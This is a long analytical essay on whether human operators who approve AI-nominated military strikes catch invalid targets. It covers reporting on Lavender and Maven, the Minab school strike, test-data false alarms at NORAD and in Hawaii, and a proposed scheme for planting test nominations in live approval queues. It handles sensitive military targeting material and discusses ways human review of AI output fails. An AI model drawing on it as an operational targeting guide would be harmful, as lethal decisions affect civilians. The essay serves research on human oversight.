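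Strike software could record the same thing by logging which parts of a file the operator opened before he approved it. An operator who approved 30 valid nominations without opening the satellite pictures would have made no mistakes, but his supervisor could see from the log that he would have missed a school in any of them. This measure uses every nomination, so it would become reliable much sooner than a score on seeds. But an operator who knew about the log could click through every page without reading, and the supervisor would need eye tracking or seeds to detect this.

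In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested the same idea with different kinds of failure. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group the automation always worked, for another it detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and for a third it failed to detect some faults. A week later, everyone worked with automation that failed in both ways.

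The group that had practised with undetected faults was very prone to accepting wrong diagnoses. These people had seen the machine fail many times, but only by missing faults, and apparently they still believed its diagnoses. Similarly, in the probe experiments, planting one letter did not help people find another. An operator who had practised with software that overlooked enemy positions might be no more careful when it nominated a school as a target.

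The training also gave the groups different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. Seeing the software fail a few times before starting work may therefore soon affect a person's trust less than what they see on the job. In a queue where nearly all nominations are valid, they would mostly see the software being right.

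## Reports on how AI-assisted strikes are approved

Armed forces keep most details of their approval queues secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether real operators approve strikes by habit. Public information comes mainly from anonymous officers, leaked findings and software demonstrations. Most reporting concerns Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which the United States used against Iran in 2026.

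### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim about approval times comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet. Its reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time.

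The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

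That explanation doesn't really contradict the officers, because an army could accept a low confidence level and also review each name quickly. Kahn and colleagues deal with the matter in a footnote and don't say how long the reviews took. The 20-second figure therefore remains a disputed claim by anonymous witnesses, with no official figure to compare it with.

Even if the claim is true, 20 seconds is not short in itself, since airport screeners spend three to five seconds on an image. Whether the check could have revealed the mistake matters more than how long it took. An operator who checks only a person's sex would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

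If 10% of the names were wrong, invalid nominations were also fairly common in this queue. Knowing how often operators refused would then put a limit on how many they caught:

highest possible hit rate = share refused / share invalid

For example, an operator who refused 1% of the names would have caught only a tenth of the invalid ones even if every refusal was correct. But neither the officers nor the military gave a refusal rate.

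### Who checks a target in Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that computer-vision models find possible targets and mark them with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

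Analysts are supposed to review and validate the software's labels, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. The demonstrations don't show how many people must approve a real order before it goes out, or how senior they must be.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former officers and other sources to describe a longer process for fixed sites such as military bases. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

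Maven may also influence which of these targets forces attack first. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. A target nominated by a person can therefore still reach the operator as a software recommendation.

Each stage of checking makes invalid nominations rarer at the next. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are invalid, and two successive reviews each catch 80% of the invalid ones without refusing any valid ones. The officer who gives final approval sees 904 nominations, of which four are invalid. That is a prevalence of about 0.4%, compared with 10% for the first reviewer. The low-prevalence effect would therefore probably be strongest at the last check before the attack.

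Maven's error rate is a poor guide to what the approving officer sees, because analysts may discard a wrongly labelled truck long before anyone proposes to attack it. According to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024.

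### The pace in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so a single officer approving them all could have spent no longer than that on each. In an earlier series of exercises, though, an American corps's targeting cell of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Twenty people sharing the 1,000 targets and working all 24 hours would have had 29 minutes for each.

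The actual time could be outside this range, because analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war, and several people may have looked at each one. Former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with the software. The daily totals make that plausible, but confirming it would require knowing the number of reviewers.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts exceed 170.

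The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures later showed a sports field, public entrances and walls painted pink and blue. But people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency's code still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received the code.

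Some American analysts had noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

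Both accounts could be right. People left an outdated label in the database, Maven passed it on, and other people did not catch it. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an omission error, a form of automation bias. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

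An operator could have read the whole file before approving the strike and still missed the mistake, because the warning was in another system and the file might have shown only a building with a military label. To discover the mistake, the operator would have had to compare current satellite pictures with old ones or search public sources. The leaked findings do not establish whether there was time to do so, or how long anyone looked at the file.

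The Pentagon's own conclusions might answer some of these questions. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date in October, but the Pentagon had not given one by 23 October. That day, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account does not contradict him, but a person could have made that decision without checking carefully.

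### Whether approval amounts to control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Their testimony is informed opinion rather than a measurement of what operators do.

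The law of war requires people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, the legal scholar Villar argues that an operator can do this with software that displays information, but not with software that produces finished target profiles, because the profiles leave out the context that gives the data its meaning.

This argument seems too strong as a general rule, because operators can still judge for themselves if they can open the evidence behind a profile and have time to read it. Maven can both display evidence and recommend targets, so whether the argument applies to Maven depends on which of these functions operators use before they approve a strike.

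### Somalia after Maven arrived

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, began with software for finding objects in drone video. The military introduced it at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines civilian harm from alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after that date. The counts below come from a summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

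| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for almost two-thirds of the increase. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, could be due to chance.

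Other changes also make it impossible to isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI.

Shabibi's main conclusion is that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but this comparison could not have detected a modest improvement. Palantir responded that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

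The counts also depend on which deaths Airwars includes. The counts for the two periods total at least 104 civilian deaths, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate includes only deaths confirmed by American forces or supported by local reporting that Airwars rated fair or better, so the new analysis probably used looser criteria.

### A Patriot crew with a minute to decide

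On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired and killed both men on board the jet. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, draws on the accident summary that Britain's Ministry of Defence issued in May 2004. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but trusted it, partly because they had not been properly trained.

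Writers often cite this as an example of automation bias. The crew may also have fired out of fear, since the missile they thought they saw could have killed them. In signal detection terms, wrongly holding fire seemed very dangerous, so even people who did not defer to machines would have demanded strong evidence before deciding not to shoot. An operator who reviews a building from a distant headquarters usually has less reason to hurry.

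People can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Rules on human judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon's January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many strikes one person may approve. It also does not require armed forces to measure how often operators catch invalid target nominations.

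International texts mention automation bias more directly. A 2023 political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of it. In May 2025, a draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate it as far as possible. Neither text specifies how a state should find out whether its operators have automation bias. Inserted test items might help with this.

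States in the UN talks also disagree about how much human involvement to require. Some ask for "meaningful" control and others for "appropriate" or "sufficient" involvement. In November 2026 a UN conference was considering whether to begin negotiating a treaty. A treaty might not cover approval queues, because the working definition includes only systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Bot Mutiny reports that this definition would exclude target identification systems such as Maven.

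The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* was introduced in the US Senate in June 2026. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to add safeguards to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

Criminal law may not deter careless approval either. Coco points out that an operator who wrongly trusts a machine may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires, which could make it harder to hold the operator responsible for failing to check.

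### The missing numbers

Four figures would make it possible to compare an approval queue with baggage screening.

| Figure | What it would show | What the accounts above provide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nominations refused | The most invalid nominations an operator could have caught | No figure for Lavender or Maven |
| Share of nominations that are invalid | How rare the cases he must catch are | A reported 10% for Lavender; no figure for Maven |
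| Time per decision | Whether he could have read the file | A disputed 20 seconds for Lavender; about a minute for the Patriot crew |
| Time until errors come to light | How soon he could learn from a mistake | A few individual cases |

Armed forces may already hold some of these data. If a user orders a strike inside Maven, the software could record which files he opened, how long he took and what he refused. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections against civilian harm.

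The share of invalid nominations is harder to establish, even with full access. Investigators would have to review a random sample of approved and refused nominations, using better information than the operators had. Counting known mistakes would not be enough, because knowing that one of 13,000 targets was a school shows only that at least one approval was wrong.

Some mistakes are officially acknowledged only long after they happen, if at all. Some people at the Pentagon reportedly knew within hours that American forces had hit the school in Minab, but by late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, August 2026) drew attention to a Pentagon report that acknowledged deaths in Yemen from the previous year.

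In a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor later said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

In Somalia, American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007, far below even the low end of Airwars' estimate. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026. Operators may receive classified assessments that the public never sees. But if the military rejects a valid report of harm, the operator who approved the strike will probably count the approval as correct.

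## Incidents in which test data entered live warning systems

Seeds could supply some of these missing figures, but a fictional nomination in a real approval queue could lead to a real attack. Armed forces and emergency agencies have taken a similar risk by running tests and drills on live missile-warning systems. Several times, people acted on the resulting warnings before anyone had established that no attack was under way.

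### A simulated Soviet attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet missile attack got into the live warning display of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD collected data from satellites and radars that could detect missile launches. It passed its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers. The system automatically sent the test scenario to all three.

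Nobody could tell from the display alone that the attack was simulated. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute their staff noticed that these data did not match NORAD's display. For example, the display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, while the radars were working normally and had detected none.

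These details come from a top-secret memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to judge the attack false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard.

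Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted too. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article on a US military website, adds that the Soviet Union noticed and responded. Both accounts conflict with Brown's memo, in which he told Carter that no American nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he wrote in secret within two weeks of the alarm, so his version is probably more reliable.

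NORAD had been testing software on its warning computers, and a simulated attack from the test somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause could be human error, computer error or both.

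NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a test centre away from the mountain, which cost $16 million according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Until the centre was ready, the Pentagon prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

### Two more leaks, March 1980

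Four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site not yet in service identified one simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test, and test data went out as real. Both times, NORAD held a formal call to evaluate the data, and no forces reacted.

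The staff recognised the second error immediately, even though the technical separation had failed, because they knew a test was under way. The organisers had told all participants about it 72 hours ahead, lights in NORAD's command centre showed that it was in progress, and everyone was on the same voice line. The operator of a seeded strike queue could not be told about the seeds in this way.

### Test messages with the wrong numbers, June 1980

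NORAD also sent the other centres a constant stream of messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's showed 9,000. Stray twos don't explain the second figure. Both figures disappeared before anyone acted. On 3 June, figures appeared and disappeared for half an hour. The times below come from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the events from official records that differ on some details.

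| Minutes after the first false reading | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC tells the crews to stop the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
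| 14 | The Pentagon calls a conference of duty officers |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, and then SAC's alert |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the report of an investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater, found that all the centres had concluded within minutes that the data were false. They did so because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between centres. NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Its own screen never showed the false missiles because its data arrived by another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of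 Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The response continued long after people had stopped believing the data. SAC's first order is easy to defend. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, so his order does not show that he believed the display. Missiles from submarines could arrive within minutes, and the crews could switch their engines off again if the alarm was false. A very low criterion for alerting crews makes sense when a miss is that much worse than a false alarm.

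The threat assessment conference is harder to justify. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off further precautions, so the Pacific Command launched its plane, which stayed in the air for several hours. NORAD had assessed the data as false about ten minutes before the plane took off. A similar lag in a strike queue could be fatal if an operator approved an invalid nomination and recognised it as invalid only after the order had gone out.

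On 6 June, NORAD tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as three days earlier. The fault recurred on lines that the other centres were still using, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. A program that NORAD had installed to catch the error did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The duty officers' conference ended after four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* criticises this second response because everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

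One of these alarms reached the White House. In an often-repeated story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from calling the president when he heard that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit June better, but in the story the cause was an exercise tape, which fits November.

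Assessments of the danger differ. GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, whereas Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. Both can be right, because a diplomatic crisis can fall well short of war, and the November alarm did prompt a secret protest from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during serious tension or a Soviet missile test. The displays were easier to disbelieve because nobody was expecting an attack on either date.

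NORAD then removed the space for the number of missiles from its line checks. It also added a display of all outgoing messages and an alarm for any that reported missiles. SAC told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Removing the space dealt most directly with the cause, because a routine check had until then differed from a warning of nuclear war by only a few digits.

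### An unannounced drill in Hawaii, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones and televisions across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency had been holding a drill, and one officer mistook it for a real attack. McGinnis (2018) gave this explanation to a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks.

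The midnight shift supervisor had started the drill as the day shift was arriving, and had mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes before. The day supervisor thought it was for the midnight shift and was not in the room. The agency held such drills without notice to imitate real conditions, according to an FCC official's remarks printed by Maui Now (2018). The recording that started this drill contained the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill."

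In January, according to Next TV, the FCC was not yet sure whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had sent the alert by accident. The officer at first refused to cooperate with the FCC. By April, McGinnis had accepted the officer's written statement that the attack had seemed real, though nobody else on duty had thought so. McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented the alert.

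Broadcasters and phone companies passed on the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's false alert within seconds, and the system gave them no discretion to question or stop it. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert. It took 13 minutes to post a correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one through the channels that had carried the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018).

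In the NORAD cases, a machine passed false data to people, whereas in Hawaii the software allowed a person to leave the drill and use the live system. The FCC therefore recommended separating the live and test environments, with clearer prompts to distinguish them, and requiring two people to approve any alert that would affect a large share of the public. KALW (2018), a California radio station, reported that the FCC also advised agencies to drop "This is not a drill" from their exercises.

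Honolulu Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that Hawaii's agency held drills far more often than is normal. More drills give staff more experience, but also more chances to send a real alert by mistake.

### Separation, marking and interlocks

The American military still runs tests and exercises on its warning systems. Smith describes an 18-member unit, set up in 1980, that reconfigures the systems about 150 times a year so that test data cannot reach anyone outside the test. At least six members work on each reconfiguration, and all participants join a voice call, as they did in March 1980. Smith reports no incident in any test the unit has overseen. The article is the military's own account, and its version of the 1979 alarm conflicts with Brown's, but the unit's work suggests how much staff time it can take to keep test data separate.

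Naval and air-defence crews also train with simulated tracks, which are fictional aircraft, ships or missiles shown on a combat console. The danger is more immediate than at NORAD, where a false warning had to pass through several more people before anyone could order a nuclear strike. On a console that controls weapons, the person who sees the false track may be the one who fires. A label can mark the track as simulated, and an interlock prevents a launch even if the operator misses the label and presses the button.

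The leak of 5 March 1980 suggests a weakness in any interlock that relies on the computer's label. The computer classified a simulated target as real, so such an interlock would have allowed the launch. Disconnecting the weapon for the whole training session avoids this problem, but the crew then cannot fire at a real attacker until someone reconnects it.

### Real warnings dismissed as tests

The opposite failure would be to dismiss a real attack as a test. Brown raised a similar concern in June 1980, when he told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. The official accounts of the American alarms and the Hawaii alert document several tests or drills that people took for real, but no real attack that people dismissed as a test.

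This difference is weak evidence of which failure is likelier, because the warning centres had no real attack to dismiss. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held about 3,850 conferences to evaluate unusual data, or seven a day. Four of these led to a threat assessment conference, and none concerned an attack on North America. The staff could have become too ready to explain warnings away, and the record of those 18 months would not have shown it.

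Hawaii's drills show one way such a habit could develop. An officer who hears "This is not a drill" in repeated drills has good reason to stop believing it, and the agency would have had no stronger wording to use in a real attack.

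## Seeding a weapon approval queue: design, arithmetic and objections

Nobody appears to have published a trial of seeding in strike approval, or a proposal to seed a live queue. Armed forces may have tried it in secret. The public record contains only a few suggestions for testing people who review AI output, and most of these concern civilian work.

### Proposals for testing human reviewers

The closest proposal is the reliance drill, described by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI system's advice and watches whether the user follows it. The mistake must be one the user would have avoided without the advice. For doctors who send patients emails drafted by AI, Hunter and colleagues suggest altering perhaps one email in a thousand and blocking the doctor from sending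 it.

They also outline a military case, in which operators use AI to spot and respond to hostile activity. They insist that these drills should take place only in a dedicated training environment, because the risk in real operations is too high. They have not tried the drills in either setting. To test whether drills work, they suggest an experiment with at least 150 medical students, some of whom would receive one or two pieces of altered advice.

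Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recommends military training exercises in which AI gives operators plausible but flawed advice. According to Defense One (2025), Chinese commanders already drill their teams to spot when their own machines are wrong. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon even monitors how AI affects users' judgement.

Civilian regulators have come closer to asking for such tests. The British data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that people who review AI decisions have a real influence on them. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, though it exempts military ones. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two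 ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist to establish, for example, whether the overseer has a stop button and has heard of automation bias. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a while and count how many of its errors the overseers catch.

A team that approved everything could pass the checklist. The second method would expose such a team, but Langer and colleagues warn that these tests are expensive and may need repeating whenever the software or staff change. They are also difficult where nobody agrees on what counts as an error. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* nevertheless calls for a test in every high-risk use.

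Planted errors can reveal things that approval rates do not. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it than when they believed a person had.

### A design for a live queue

Suppose an armed force decided to seed a live queue despite the warning from Hunter and colleagues. It could give the job to a small team outside the operators' chain of command, including a targeting analyst, a military lawyer and someone who has investigated past mistakes. The team would copy old nominations that later checks had confirmed valid, move them to invented places, and put one defect into each.

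| Why the nomination is invalid | What the team changes | What the operator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a school | Adds a recent picture with a playground in it | The playground |
| The intelligence is out of date | Moves the last sighting back beyond the permitted limit | The date |
| The file describes the wrong building | Shifts the coordinates by 300 metres | The picture and the map disagree |
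| Nobody completed a required check | Deletes the estimate of civilian harm | The gap |

The last kind may be the easiest to overlook. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of AI systems that review scientific papers. The first 100 planted errors were so basic that the systems quickly found them, so the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make harder ones. In one paper, for example, they removed the sentence explaining how the study had calculated its main measure.

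Before using a seed, the team would show it to three experienced reviewers who had plenty of time and did not know what was wrong with it. If any of them approved it, the team would discard it, because an operator should not be marked down for a debatable case. The team could also write a valid version of each seed, identical except for the defect, and count refusing it as a false alarm.

Seeds would need the same layout, file number format and range of software ratings as real nominations, and would have to arrive at random times. Analysts whose names appeared on them would have to consent. Operators would know that the programme existed but not which nominations were seeds. To check the disguise, the team could show operators a mix of seeded and real invalid nominations and ask them to guess which were seeds.

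As soon as the operator approved or refused a seed, the software would tell him that it was a test and show him the defect. Real nominations would bring no message, and training would have to stress that getting no message after an approval does not mean that the strike is valid.

The most important part of the design is the safeguard that keeps an approved seed from reaching a weapon. One option is to label each seed as fictional and have the weapon system reject anything with that label. This is dangerous because a seed that lost its label could pass for real, as a simulated attack did on NORAD's live display in November 1979. A safer rule is to reject everything that lacks a release code. Real nominations would get a code when analysts created them, and seeds would never have one. If the software lost data, it would be more likely to block a real strike than to release a fictional one.

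Even a reliable barrier might not be enough. Suppose 20 operators each work 25 shifts a month, see an average of 1.8 seeds a shift and approve a fifth of them, which makes 180 approved seeds a month. If the barrier fails one time in 10,000, the chance that at least one seed gets through is about 2% a month. A second, equally reliable and fully independent barrier would cut this to about two in a million, but barriers that rely on the same database or the same technician are not independent.

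Software could not stop an operator from telephoning an aircrew directly if he believed that a seed showed a rocket launcher about to fire. The duty officer would therefore have to check a list of the seeds in use before passing on any strike order. She would also need the power to suspend seeding in an emergency, although the scores would then cover only the calmer hours.

### How many seeds it takes to judge an operator

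A supervisor might want to act when an operator approves three seeds in a row. Someone who refuses 80% of seeds has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of approving any given three, so this rule would rarely flag him on the first three seeds. But over 100 seeds, he has a 47% chance of approving three in a row at some point. The rule would also usually miss a worse operator at first, because someone who refuses only half of all seeds has just a 12.5% chance of approving the first three.

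A fixed number of seeds with a cut-off works better. Suppose the supervisor waits for 17 seeds and flags anyone who has refused 10 or fewer. An operator who refuses 80% of seeds in the long run has a 3.8% chance of being flagged by bad luck, while one who refuses 50% has an 83% chance.

If an operator handles 60 nominations a shift and 3% of them are seeds, he sees 1.8 seeds a shift on average. The table shows how long it would take to reach different judgements.

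| Purpose | Seeds | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an operator who refuses 80% from one who refuses 50% | 17 | 10 |
| Estimate a refusal rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points | 100 | 56 |
| Tell 80% from 70%, with about the same error rates as in the first row | 130 | 72 |

With a 3.8% rate of false accusation per operator, a single round of 17 seeds each has a 54% chance of flagging at least one of 20 operators who all refuse 80% of seeds. If one operator in ten refuses only half of the seeds and the rest refuse 80%, about 29% of those flagged will be good operators. A flag should therefore lead to more seeds or a conversation, not punishment.

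The unit is much easier to measure than any one operator. Its twenty operators together see 36 seeds a shift, so the unit would see 100 seeds within three shifts. If it refused only half of them, its commander would have good reason to suspect the workload or the software before suspecting any one operator.

An operator's score on seeds also needs to be reported with their refusal rate on real nominations. Suppose two operators both refuse 80% of seeds, but one refuses 3% of real nominations and the other 15%. If nearly all real nominations are valid, the 3% and 15% are roughly the operators' false alarm rates. The first operator's d′ is then about 2.7 and the second's about 1.9. The second operator is worse at telling valid nominations from invalid ones and gets the same score on seeds only by refusing more.

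If seeds were as hard to catch as real invalid nominations, they could also help to estimate how many real nominations are invalid, a figure missing from public accounts of Maven:

highest possible share invalid = share of real nominations refused / share of seeds refused

If an operator refused 0.4% of real nominations and 80% of seeds, and caught invalid nominations as often as seeds, then at most 0.5% of the real nominations in his queue were invalid. However, airport screeners found real test objects less often than projected ones. If operators also found seeds easier to catch than invalid nominations, the true share could be higher than 0.5%.

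Most of the invalid nominations an operator sees would be fictional. If 1% of real nominations are invalid, a shift contains on average 1.8 seeds and 0.58 real invalid nominations, so about three-quarters of the invalid ones are seeds. If only 0.1% of real nominations are invalid, 97% are seeds. Operators would then learn about invalid nominations almost entirely from examples written by the seeding team.

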